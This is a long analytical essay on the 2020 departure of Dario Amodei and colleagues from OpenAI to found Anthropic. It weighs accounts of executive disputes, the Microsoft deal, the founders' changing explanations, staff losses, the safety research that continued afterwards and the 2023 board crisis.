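The conduct that Altman alleged might not have been wrong. OpenAI's board existed to hold the company to its mission, and it could hardly supervise its chief executive if everything it heard about him came from him. An employee who believed that Altman had misled people about the Microsoft contract would have had good reason to tell the directors. Altman also had reason to be nervous, because one of the directors was Daniela's husband. A campaign of complaints to the board by the head of research and his sister could look to him like an attempt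 to take over, whatever its purpose. Neither account reports that he acted against them.

### The peer reviews

By March 2020 relations among the executives were so tense that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long review of Daniela, accusing her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. He first showed it to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela wrote a long point-by-point rebuttal. The argument grew so fierce that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

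The meaning of Brockman's complaint about bureaucracy depends on what Daniela's processes were. Farrow and Marantz describe her as working in safety and policy, and OpenAI was then preparing to sell access to GPT-3, which safety staff opposed. If the processes were checks on a model before its release, Brockman was also complaining about safety work. If they were rules about hiring or meetings, this was an ordinary office dispute. Hagey and Jin do not specify, so the reviews are good evidence of hostility but not of its cause. They also show that Altman approved Brockman's severe criticism of Daniela before she had read it, which would not have helped her see him as neutral.

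### What Sutskever said under oath

Most of these stories are about how Altman and Brockman treated the Amodeis. Sutskever gave another view in his 1 October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. The Information reported on the deposition when it became public.

Lawyers questioned Sutskever about a 52-page memo he wrote in 2023 at the request of OpenAI's independent directors, when he believed they should dismiss Altman. In it, he accused Altman of lying and of setting his executives against one another. His examples included "Daniela versus Mira", which he had heard about from Mira Murati, and "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". According to the passage about the second conflict that OpenAI's lawyer read aloud, Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman did not take a firm position.

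Sutskever explained that he had faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. He did not know exactly what the conditions were, but they seemed unfair to him overall, and he thought Altman should have "rejected them outright".

Neither the memo, as read out, nor Sutskever's answers give a date for the demand. It could have come in early 2018, when Amodei set conditions for staying and Altman made promises to both sides, or in late 2020, when Amodei again set conditions and refused to work with Brockman. The demand in the memo goes well beyond what he is reported to have asked for in 2018, which slightly favours the later date. If Amodei already wanted control of all research in 2018, commercialization cannot be the reason, because OpenAI had not yet taken Microsoft's money or sold anything. If he first asked for it in 2020, he may have concluded from the Microsoft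 deal and the API that he needed that control to protect what he cared about.

Sutskever was not a neutral witness. As chief scientist, he would have lost authority if Amodei had taken over all research. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. But he had tried to get Altman dismissed and had written a similar memo criticizing Brockman, so he was hardly protecting either of them. A larger weakness is that his knowledge seems to have been partly second-hand. Discussing another passage of the memo, he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". His testimony is sound evidence that he believed Amodei had made the demand and that he blamed Altman for leaving it unanswered, but it is weaker evidence of exactly what Amodei asked for.

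### Who won

| Episode | What was at stake | Outcome | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissals, 2017 | Authority, treatment of staff | Musk got his cuts | Later interviews; Altman's 2026 testimony |
| Selling AGI to governments, autumn 2017 | Safety, money | Leaders dropped the idea after staff talked of quitting | Documents from the time; later interviews; OpenAI disputes the account |
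| Altman's promises, early 2018 | Authority, honesty | Amodei stayed, on a weaker promise than he had thought | Later interviews; all three parties confirm the pact to step down |
| Language project, 2018 or 2019 | Authority | The Amodeis kept Brockman out | Later interviews |
| Promotion, November 2019 | Authority, credit | Amodei got what he asked for | Altman's email to the board |
| Accusation of plotting, early 2020 | Honesty, access to the board | No clear winner | Amodei's notes; later interviews; Altman disputes the details |
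| Peer reviews, March 2020 | Authority | No clear winner | Later interviews |
| Demand to run all research, undated | Authority | Altman neither accepted nor refused | Sutskever's 2023 memo and 2025 testimony |

There is little sign that the safety-minded staff lost posts or resources to people who cared more about products before the end of 2020. The future founders of Anthropic ran OpenAI's most important project and kept a co-founder out of it. Their leader rose to vice president of research and had a written assurance of equal treatment with the other two.

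Amodei's team could decide how to train GPT-3 but not what OpenAI did with the results. It could not keep Microsoft from getting a veto over mergers, and the safety staff's objections did not stop the API. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao writes that many safety-minded people came to feel that the company had twisted projects they had begun for safety into something opposed to their values. Hao describes this feeling as spreading after the split, so they may not have felt this way in 2019, although the conditions for it already existed.

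Employees talked of quitting over the countries plan, Amodei made his staying conditional in 2018, and Daniela offered to give up the language project. Each time, Altman gave ground because he feared losing them. The group had real power as long as he feared this, but it had no permanent right to decide anything.

A sceptic could argue that most of these fights had nothing to do with safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* finds plenty of support for the safety explanation in Hagey's reporting, but also personal slights, power struggles and a constant feeling of being overlooked. The table supports the sceptic's view, since authority appears in it far more often than safety.

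The usual reply is that authority over research was itself a safety question, because someone who expects AGI to be dangerous will care who directs the work and will want to keep out people whose judgement he distrusts. This is reasonable, but anyone who wanted power at OpenAI could have made the same argument, and Brockman and Sutskever had used a version of it against Musk. A better test is whether the group asked for particular safeguards or for positions. In the disputes over the countries plan and the merger clause, they objected to something specific that they thought dangerous. In the other episodes, as far as anyone has reported, they wanted a title, a reporting line or the exclusion of a colleague.

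### The last talks

In late 2020, while staff were working from home because of Covid, a group formed around Dario Amodei to leave and start its own company. Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

Since the promotion, Amodei had reported to Altman, who could overrule him. Under the first condition, Amodei would have reported to the board instead, so if Altman had wanted to release a model that Amodei wanted to hold back, the directors would have had to decide. This was a sensible protection for someone who thought the chief executive had misled him about a contract, because the directors were legally bound to the mission and would no longer depend on Altman for their knowledge of the research. It would also have left Altman as chief executive of a research company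 without authority over its research. Few chief executives would agree to that, and it is easy to understand why Sutskever thought such terms were unfair.

The two conditions were hard to reconcile, at least on paper. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all directors, so Amodei would have been reporting to a board that included Brockman, whom he refused to work with. To satisfy Amodei fully, Altman would probably have had to remove Brockman from both the board and the company's management. That is close to the demand in Sutskever's memo.

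Amodei may not have expected Altman to accept his terms. Hagey and Jin describe the group as already coming together before they mention the visit, and a person who has decided to leave can set terms he knows will be refused. But Amodei had previously won concessions from Altman by threatening to leave, and he may have thought he could do so again. This time Altman did not agree.

The group chose Daniela to lead the exit negotiations alongside lawyers. The terms they reached are not public. Dario wrote a long memo contrasting two kinds of AI company, one led by the market and the other by the public good. Within weeks, he, Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues had left.

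## The reasons given for leaving

Altman refused the terms on which Dario Amodei would have stayed, but that doesn't explain why Amodei wanted to leave. Anthropic's founders have explained this many times since 2020, and their emphasis has moved from research to safety to trust. Nearly everyone who has offered an explanation stood to gain from it, so it matters when each spoke and what they were doing at the time.

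### December 2020

OpenAI announced Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020. OpenAI (2020) wrote that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, which "will probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman thanked him and looked forward to years of collaboration. OpenAI also quoted from Amodei's remarks at a staff meeting earlier that month, in which he thanked Altman, wished everyone well, and said that everyone in the field had to work together because they all wanted safe AGI.

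The warm tone of OpenAI's statement is weak evidence about why Amodei left, because OpenAI chose which of his words to print and the two sides had been negotiating his exit through lawyers. OpenAI also had a new product to sell and would take more money from Microsoft within three months, so it had good reason not to suggest that its head of research had resigned over safety.

The remark about products is more useful, because OpenAI could easily have left it out. It describes what the group planned to do next, which is not quite the same as why they left, but people who say they want to do less product work have usually been somewhere that does more of it than they like. In the same announcement, OpenAI put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships, praised her work on launching the API, and made safety part of her job. OpenAI called this integration, but someone who thought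 products already had too much influence over research would probably have seen it differently. The promotion came too late to have caused the departure.

Amodei was blunter in a memo he wrote during his last weeks at OpenAI, according to an article by Hagey and Jin carried by To Vima. He divided AI companies into two types. In the journalists' paraphrase, market companies "like OpenAI" expected to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company would do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. Amodei thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

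Amodei's memo is the best evidence that commerce had something to do with the departure. He wrote it while he still worked at OpenAI, years before he had a large business to defend. He was also assembling a group to leave with him, so he may have written it partly to persuade people to join. He accepted a substantial share for commerce, a quarter, and objected only to the proportion. Hagey and Jin do not specify whether the percentages referred to staff, compute or something less definite.

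### Two people and the Financial Times

On 28 May 2021, the day Anthropic announced its first $124 million of funding, the Financial Times reported that two people familiar with the matter attributed the split from OpenAI to "differences over the group's direction after it took a landmark $1bn investment from Microsoft". Matuschak quotes the sentence in *Anthropic AI*, a page of research notes.

The wording places the differences after the investment, but people may have disagreed about something else. In the seventeen months between the deal and the departure, OpenAI also launched the API and licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, and "direction" could refer to those decisions too. The two sources may have been Anthropic founders, OpenAI employees or investors, so readers cannot know what they stood to gain. But they spoke within five months of the split, before the two companies were selling competing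 products. Their account is close to the one Amodei later denied.

### A bet on safety

The founders' early explanations were positive and rather vague. In a recorded conversation in March 2022, Dario Amodei said that his group at OpenAI had been making a "focused bet" on scaling plus safety inside a larger organisation, and had concluded that it would be better to have an organisation that made all its strategic decisions with that bet in mind. Daniela Amodei said they had wanted to bring the group together to build steerable, interpretable and reliable systems.

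Dario gave much the same answer in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (July 2023). The editors' introduction refers to his "concerns with OpenAI", but he voiced none in the interview. He said that his group believed in scaling and in the need for safety work "even more so than most people there", and added, "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together."

He described a difference of degree between colleagues, which is much milder than the popular version, in which OpenAI did not take safety seriously. He also mentioned trust within his own group, but did not say whether it extended to anyone else.

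Daniela has kept to positive reasons for leaving. At Stanford in 2026 she said that the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something" (McDowell, 2026). She said they had wanted an organisation with safety and responsibility at the forefront, and thought it would be easier to build one than to realise their vision inside OpenAI. She also said they incorporated as a public benefit corporation because they were "going to be a commercial entity" and wanted to do it the right way.

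This kind of explanation suits a company that is hiring researchers and looking for customers, because it makes the founders look principled without starting a fight. But it leaves out what must have convinced Amodei that he could not pursue his bet at OpenAI. The company had a Charter about safe AGI and a safety team, and it had given him the computing power he needed to train GPT-3.

### A clash over catastrophe

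Karen Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* that the split, which she calls "The Divorce", happened because Amodei and his co-founders fundamentally disagreed with Altman and the other executives over how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilization.

Hao connects the dispute with effective altruism, a movement that uses explicit reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. Many of OpenAI's safety staff were early followers. The movement relies heavily on expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. For example, if AI had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be 80 million lives. Reducing the chance to 0.9% would save eight million lives in expectation, before counting future generations. Someone who reasons this way can care more about a small change in the odds than about almost anything else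 a company does.

Amodei complained that Altman was evasive. An employee of an ordinary software company might have put up with this, but Amodei, in Hao's words, saw "alarming, immoral behavior that could jeopardize the fate of humanity". In her account, the fear of catastrophe made the distrust serious enough to end the relationship.

Hao does not appear to be trying to flatter Anthropic. She writes that it later used the contrast with OpenAI to its advantage, and that both camps claimed the moral authority to keep AI development under their own control. But the statement about a fundamental disagreement is her summary, not a quotation from anyone involved, and OpenAI's leaders, including Brockman, also talked about catastrophe. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, Amodei put the chance of things going wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%" just after the interviewer pointed out that Altman was giving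 similar warnings.

If both sides said they had the same fear, either they disagreed about how far it should guide decisions or one side was insincere. Amodei eventually concluded, at least in public, that one side was insincere.

### The 2024 denial

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024, Amodei called "false" the claim that the group left because it did not like the deal with Microsoft. He also denied claims that it left because it did not like commercialization. He said his group had built GPT-3, the model that OpenAI commercialized, and that he had been involved in commercializing it himself.

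He conceded that there had been a lot of discussion, and "a lot of questions about exactly how we do the deal with Microsoft". He said that the issue with commercialization, too, was how to do it. He wanted a cautious, straightforward and honest way of bringing powerful AI into the world, and he wanted safety to be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting".

The denial is believable, though limited. Amodei's research had benefited from the Microsoft deal, and he stayed for six months after the API launch. OpenAI was selling access to a model through an API when he left, and he later built a company that earned most of its revenue the same way. He had also allowed for a market side in his memo.

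The explanation Amodei gave Fridman was also convenient, because by late 2024 Anthropic was selling its own models and had taken billions from Amazon and Google. If Amodei had said that a safety-minded laboratory should not accept a cloud company's money or sell its models, Fridman could have asked why Anthropic was doing both.

The denial also leaves out how much of a company should be commercial. Amodei had written about this in December 2020, but in 2024 he spoke only about how the company did business. Someone who wants a laboratory to be one-quarter commercial and sees it becoming mostly commercial dislikes commercialization in the ordinary sense of the word, even if he is happy to sell things.

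"Exactly how we do the deal" is also a broad phrase. It might refer to how Altman conducted the negotiations, what he told the staff, or the terms of the deal, which gave Microsoft a veto over mergers and a licence to some of OpenAI's technology. Amodei's circle thought these commercial terms bore on safety. He can truthfully say that OpenAI's taking Microsoft's money was not why he left and still have objected strongly to what OpenAI gave in return.

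Amodei also said "we", but he knows his own reasons better than those of the dozen or so people who left with him. The Financial Times' sources gave more weight than he did to the period after the Microsoft deal. If either source was among those who left, the group may not have had one shared reason.

### From "who knows" to dishonesty

On Fridman's podcast, Amodei had discussed honesty only hypothetically. He said you might think that the people you work for are dishonest, but "Who knows? Maybe you're right, maybe you're not." He called such drama "profoundly uninteresting".

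He was less restrained eight months later, on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He said that he started a company because others he had worked for were not really run to make the world better. They often told recruits that they were, but over the years he concluded that the story "was not sincere". The host, Alex Kantrowitz, said his guest was plainly talking about OpenAI.

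Kantrowitz then raised an objection to the safety explanation. Amodei had run the GPT-3 project and controlled half of OpenAI's compute. If safety depends on whoever builds the most capable models, he was already in a position to influence it, and by leaving he gave up that position to people he trusted less.

Amodei agreed that he had held that share of the compute for a time, for example while his team was scaling up GPT-3. But he said that training a model does not let you decide whether the company releases it, how the company is governed, how it handles its personnel or what it claims in public. He had come to think that safety and capability research were too closely intertwined to pursue separately, so the way to improve the field was through organisational decisions, including when to release a model and when to study it internally. He said this was one of the reasons he and some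 of the other founders left.

Amodei's answer makes it hard to argue that OpenAI gave the group too few resources. He didn't explicitly mention commerce in it, but he described a lack of control over decisions like the release of GPT-3, which was a commercial one. The Decoder took the main point of the interview to be a loss of trust in the leadership's sincerity, which Amodei did stress. He said that working for someone insincere meant "contributing to something bad", however much technical progress you made.

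Dario Amodei went further in June 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him what had really happened. His full reply is in the extended interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He said there had been valid disagreements about safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", and that people at Anthropic disagreed with him too. He said it became very hard to stay when you felt that you could not trust someone, that their values "are not what they say they are", and when you saw "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty". Bloomberg's shorter cut, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), released a week earlier, leaves out the last phrase.

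Business Today quoted Amodei's remarks about trust from this interview but repeated the older explanation that concerns about AI safety and governance had led him to leave, even though he had just said that safety disagreements were not enough reason to leave.

His answer is also hard to reconcile with his sister's. Daniela described leaving as running towards something rather than away from something, although people can do both. In the same year, Dario described something that most people would run away from. She may have been more diplomatic in front of business students, or the two of them may have had somewhat different reasons.

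### Whether the rivalry produced the accusation

Amodei criticised OpenAI more harshly as it became his main competitor. Shortly before the 2025 interview, Anthropic had cut off the coding company Windsurf from its best models after learning that OpenAI planned to buy it. Hagey and Jin report that by early 2026 Anthropic internally called its brand strategy the "healthy alternative", and that Amodei had compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies. When Altman announced a deal for classified work with the Defense Department during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to staff. He wrote that the facts suggested a pattern of behaviour he had often seen from Altman, and a few months later he used nearly the same phrase to explain why he had left OpenAI.

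Anthropic markets itself as trustworthy, so it benefits from a founding story about dishonesty at OpenAI. That is a good reason to discount the later statements, but the distrust predates the companies' rivalry and already appears in the notes Amodei kept at OpenAI.

People with no stake in Anthropic reached similar conclusions about Altman. According to a report by Hao cited by Fortune (2025), Murati told staff in 2023 that she did not feel comfortable about him "leading us to AGI", and Sutskever said that he should not be the one with "the finger on the button". Sutskever had found Amodei's demands unfair, so he was hardly taking Amodei's side. Their doubts concern a later period and do not confirm any particular account of 2019 or 2020. Sutskever also backed down and signed a letter calling for Altman's return, although Fortune (2026) reported his testimony that he did so to keep the company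 from being destroyed.

The early statements also need discounting, because the founders had a motive to be polite. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic was a small company in a small field and had little to gain from calling the head of the leading laboratory a liar. What Amodei wrote before he left is a better guide than these statements or the later ones, which the founders had a motive to make harsh. It contains both complaints, about Altman's conduct in his notes and about a company too devoted to the market in his memo.

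### Power and credit

Hagey and Jin accept that the founders left over safety concerns, but they add "personal wounds that have never healed", including struggles over power and credit. The emphasis on power helps OpenAI because it makes the departures look like an office quarrel rather than a matter of principle. But several scenes they report make Altman look evasive, which a story planted by OpenAI would not do.

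Amodei's resentment over credit is the weaker half of this explanation, because in 2019 he was promoted and promised equal publicity. When he left, OpenAI publicly credited him and Sutskever with jointly leading its research direction.

Power is harder to dismiss as a reason for leaving, partly because the founders' own statements support it. Dario Amodei said in 2022 that he wanted an organisation that could make every strategic decision with his bet in mind. In 2024 he told Fridman that setting an example from outside changes people's behaviour far better than arguing with them when "they're your boss". Daniela Amodei told her Stanford audience that she and Dario had managed all five of their co-founders at OpenAI. The group already had its own leaders and way of working, but it did not have the final say at OpenAI.

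A person can want the final say out of conscience, ambition, or both. Amodei said that disagreement alone would not have made him leave, which implies that he could have accepted being overruled by someone honest. Nobody can test that now, but Sutskever testified that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, which suggests that he was not very willing to be overruled by anyone. Amodei might have replied that by then he no longer trusted the people above him.

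### The view from OpenAI

Brockman traces the difference between the companies to his 2016 argument with Amodei over how much to tell the public, in which Brockman favoured openness. His account casts OpenAI as the company that trusts the public. It may describe a real difference in temperament, but it explains the departure poorly, since Amodei joined OpenAI after that argument and stayed for more than four years. Hagey and Jin also point out that Amodei has become one of the most outspoken public figures on the dangers of AI.

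Altman has spoken more gently about Anthropic than Amodei has about him. Bloomberg's narrator quotes Altman as saying that, despite his differences with the company, "I mostly trust them". The remark sounds generous and also makes Amodei's hostility look personal.

In May 2026, Musk's lawyer cross-examined Altman under oath about the charge of dishonesty. *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reproduces part of the exchange. Asked whether he told lies to advance his business interests, Altman said no. Asked whether he had misled people he did business with, he said, "I do not think so." When the lawyer said that such people had repeatedly called him a liar, he replied, "I've heard people say that." The lawyer then took him through the accusations one by one, including those of Dario and Daniela Amodei.

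The oath gives these answers some weight, because a false statement could have serious consequences. But "I do not think so" only expresses Altman's opinion of his own conduct and would be hard to prove false. Although he rejects the accusation, the exchange does not show what he thinks drove the Amodeis out.

### What is left of the commercial explanation

Most of these accounts are compatible. Amodei and his colleagues thought AI might be catastrophic, so they cared a lot about how OpenAI would behave as its models improved. Microsoft's veto over mergers weakened a protection that Amodei valued. Altman reportedly denied that the veto existed, which may have troubled Amodei more, because every later assurance about safety would depend on Altman's word. OpenAI then began selling GPT-3, and Amodei concluded that building the models gave him too little say in what happened to them. He asked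 for more authority and did not get it.

In this sequence of events, much of the distrust came from the commercial deal, so trust and Microsoft are less distinct as reasons for leaving than Amodei's denial suggested. But the dismissals of 2017 and Altman's conflicting promises in early 2018 had damaged trust before OpenAI had any investors. Amodei and Brockman would also still have been fighting over the language models if Microsoft had never invested.

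The claim that safety-minded staff left because they opposed making money is therefore wrong, at least for Amodei. His memo supports a narrower claim, that he thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial, and the veto over mergers supports his view that it had accepted terms that compromised safety. The evidence that Altman was not honest with him about those terms is largely Amodei's own word and notes.

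His conditions for staying concerned whom he would report to and work with. Hagey and Jin do not report that he asked Altman to renegotiate with Microsoft, restrict the API or spend less on products. The Microsoft contract was already signed and GPT-3 already licensed, so he may have thought it useless to reopen either. Direct access to the board would also have given him some influence over the next deal. Even so, if commerce had been his main grievance, he would probably have asked for at least one commercial change.

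## Who left, what safety work remained, and how later departures compare

Whatever the group's reasons for leaving, its departure could have damaged OpenAI's safety work, but outsiders had little information at the time to judge whether it had. In its announcement of 29 December 2020, OpenAI named only Dario Amodei among those leaving and mentioned "a handful" of colleagues. Altman added that the company's focus on research, especially on safety, had "never been stronger".

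### The leavers

In a thread called *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, readers of the online forum LessWrong worked out most of the other names from Twitter posts and LinkedIn profiles. Later records bring the list to 13 people who left OpenAI around that time and joined Anthropic.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Left | GPT-3 author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | December 2020 | Yes |
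| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | December 2020 | No |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Around the end of 2020 | Yes |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | Around the end of 2020 | No |
| Tom Brown | Led the engineering of GPT-3 | Around the end of 2020 | Yes |
| Sam McCandlish | Research on scaling | Around the end of 2020 | Yes |
| Jared Kaplan | Consultant on scaling | Unclear | Yes |
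| Ben Mann | Helped develop GPT-3 | Around the end of 2020 | Yes |
| Tom Henighan | Technical staff, safety | Around the end of 2020 | Yes |
| Nicholas Joseph | Technical staff | January 2021 | No |
| Amanda Askell | Policy research | February 2021 | Yes |
| Danny Hernandez | Policy research | Unclear | No |
| Kamal Ndousse | Technical staff | Unclear | No |

The total matches Hagey and Jin's count of the two Amodeis and nearly a dozen others. It may be missing Catherine Olsson, whom Matuschak also names among the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic. The date of her exit is unclear, and some of Anthropic's early recruits had left OpenAI before the split. Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, had no staff job at OpenAI to leave.

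Sources differ on the number of founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, counts the Amodeis and "five other co-founders". *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) lists the five as Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah. The list omits Mann, who has been at Anthropic since it began in January 2021, though a company spokesperson said it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder. Palazzolo's organisation chart for The Information, *Anthropic*, shows all seven official founders leaving OpenAI in 2020. Others followed over the next two months.

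Some people left that winter for other work. Jacob Jackson went to build an image search engine. Paul Christiano, who managed the alignment team, left at the end of January and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where he was at first the only researcher.

In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session that April, Christiano wrote that he had left mainly to do more theoretical work, and would probably have gone sooner if a colleague's departure had not left him in charge of the team. But he said the timing was "definitely not a complete coincidence". Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had left, and with safety work there already in upheaval, it felt like a good time to change the team's manager. He admitted that this might be a rationalization. He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied alignment research, which suggests he did not think the split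 had ruined it.

Holden Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until the autumn of 2021. He resigned over the potential conflict with his wife's new company, according to a timeline of the board by Loeber, who could not find the exact date. Helen Toner, who had worked for Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, joined the board on 8 September. The board kept a director from the same circle, but no longer had one who could hear the head of research's views through family. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported.

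### How much of OpenAI left

OpenAI lost a small share of its staff to Anthropic, 12 employees not counting Kaplan. Its headcount at the end of 2020 is uncertain. OpenAI LP had about 100 people in March 2019. Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* counted about 145 researchers in August 2022, around half the organisation, which implies a total of about 290. Steady growth between those dates would give OpenAI 170 to 200 employees at the time of the split, making the loss 6% or 7%. If it had not grown at all since March 2019, the loss would be 12%.

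The GPT-3 paper lists 31 authors, which gives a firmer base for calculating the share who left. Eight of the 31, or 26%, went to Anthropic, including Brown and Mann, the first two authors listed, and Dario Amodei, the last. In machine learning, the first authors usually did most of the work and the last is usually a senior researcher, so the percentage probably understates the loss.

How many people left the safety and policy teams depends on who counts as a member. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, considered it a misconception that most of its alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. The main alignment team had seven members at the time of the split. In August 2022, four of them were still at OpenAI and none was at Anthropic.

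Other readers objected that this was literally true but misleading, and Hilton added a note that the fact alone did not give a complete picture. It leaves out Olah's interpretability group, the policy researchers and the managers above them all. Daniela Amodei had led safety and policy since May 2020, according to The Decoder. (She took that post two months after Brockman accused her of creating bureaucratic processes, so he was probably complaining about something other than safety checks.)

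On a broader definition, at least six of the people who left worked in safety or policy: Daniela Amodei, Clark, Olah, Askell, Hernandez and Henighan. By Hilton's figures, 45 of roughly 290 employees worked in alignment or policy research in 2022. If the proportion was the same at the end of 2020, the group had about 27 to 31 people, and six would be about a fifth of it. But alignment research seems to have grown faster than the company between 2020 and 2022, so the group was probably smaller. If it had 20 members, OpenAI lost 30% of them to Anthropic, and Christiano's departure would bring the total loss to 35%.

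The percentages differ so much because many of those who left had built large models, which they regarded as part of making AI safe. Counting a single alignment team misses them, and a headcount gives a vice president the same weight as a new engineer. Within about two months, OpenAI lost its head of research, its head of safety and policy, its policy director, and the leaders of interpretability and alignment. These people were the best placed to object to a decision and be heard, and losing them probably mattered more than the percentage of staff who left.

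### What remained in 2021

OpenAI quickly replaced Christiano with Jan Leike, who joined in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, according to the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). By the end of April, Christiano was describing the alignment team as continuing under Leike. Leike was already familiar with the team's work, having written a 2017 paper with Christiano, Brown, Dario Amodei and two others on training AI systems from human preferences.

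OpenAI's alignment researchers kept publishing. In September 2021 they described a model that summarized whole books by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries, so that a person could check each step without reading the book. WebGPT, which followed in December, was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited its sources, which made its answers easier to check. Both projects explored ways for people to supervise an AI on tasks that are hard to judge unaided.

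The departures hurt interpretability much more, and this is their clearest harm to a line of safety research. Interpretability researchers examine the inside of a neural network to find out why it produces a particular output. According to Hilton, most of OpenAI's work on it stopped after the split. Several members of Olah's group stayed, but most of them moved to other subjects. As far as anyone has reported, the work faded because Olah, who led it, had left, not because OpenAI closed the group to save money.

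By August 2022, OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers, 15 policy researchers and 100 people working on capabilities. The 30 included people making current products behave better as well as people studying how to control much more capable systems, so the number is not strictly comparable with the seven of 2020. Hilton, who reported that Sutskever was spending half his time on safety, thought OpenAI should put more into alignment but called its existing work "much more than just a token effort".

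Hilton was an employee when he wrote this, and Altman and Murati reviewed a draft. In March 2026 he warned readers that many of his claims no longer held, and that OpenAI and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements". He did not single out the headcounts, which colleagues could easily have corrected at the time. His opinions about what the leaders really cared about deserve less trust than the headcounts.

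Part of the safety work also became procedural. OpenAI was already reviewing customers' applications before launch, and in mid-2021 it hired at least one person to help set up safety policies and processes for the API. Such procedures help prevent misuse by customers, but they do little for an employee who doubts that the company should release its next model or sign its next contract, which were the decisions Amodei had wanted to influence.

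After the split, OpenAI did less interpretability research, rebuilt its alignment team, and handled more of its day-to-day safety work through formal rules. Eighteen months later, it had more alignment researchers but less seniority among its safety staff, since nobody who joined in 2021 had the standing of the vice president who had built GPT-3.

### InstructGPT as research and product

The most successful alignment project of this period, InstructGPT, was also commercial. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so a user who typed a question might get back more questions. InstructGPT was much better at doing what the user asked, and OpenAI made it the default model in its API in January 2022.

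OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the first model's parameters so that the second model would score its answers higher. Many of the prompts came from customers of the API, so the product supplied data for the research.

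In the InstructGPT paper of March 2022, contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, so the method suited a company that paid for its processing time.

InstructGPT's safety results were good but uneven. It made up facts less often than GPT-3 and produced less toxic text when a prompt told it to be respectful. But it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for it. A model that follows instructions better will do so even when they are harmful, and OpenAI had told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training.

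"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" lists as authors Leike, other alignment researchers, and Peter Welinder, who had signed the API's launch announcement. It also lists Christiano and Askell, who had left OpenAI by the time it came out. Some of the work must therefore date from before the split, and some of the people OpenAI lost helped it recover afterwards.

In the 2023 interview with Filan, Leike said that this kind of training would not scale to much more capable systems, because it assumes that people understand in detail what a system is doing. He also discussed the "alignment tax", the performance a developer gives up to make a model safer, and said that a better aligned but less capable chatbot would have a hard time in the market. InstructGPT had avoided this problem because customers preferred the aligned model. Research on controlling systems that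 do not exist yet has no customers, so a company that sells models has less immediate reason to pay for it.

### The 2023 board crisis

People often describe the founding of Anthropic as an early example of a pattern at OpenAI: employees worried about safety clash with Altman over commercial priorities and leave. Calling it an early example implies that the later conflicts had the same cause.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Sutskever and Toner were among those who voted to dismiss him. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. A New York Times article from that week reported that the board had been feuding for over a year, partly over who should fill its empty seats.

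Citing three people familiar with the attempt, the Times article also reported that Amodei and other researchers had gone to the board "to try to push Mr. Altman out" and left after they failed. Willison quotes this claim in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. If it is true, the two episodes were very similar, and Altman's suspicion of a plot in early 2020 was either right or premature.

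Hagey and Jin give a different account, reporting only two conditions that Amodei set for staying, neither of which was Altman's removal. The Times's sources spoke days after another group had tried to remove Altman, which may have affected their memories. Still, the Times had three sources, more than most stories about this period have, and complaints to the directors could easily have become a request to replace Altman.

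The directors in 2023 had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, which the Anthropic group never had, but they still lost. The threat of resignations, which in 2017 had helped stop a plan to sell AGI to governments, now protected Altman. By then ChatGPT was hugely popular and many employees had valuable stakes in the company, so the staff had much more to lose if OpenAI fell apart. Loyalty and fear of chaos must also explain some of the signatures.

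The board complained about Altman's honesty, as Amodei later did, and named no product or investor, so the crisis was not clearly a dispute about commercialization.

### Leike's resignation and the promised compute

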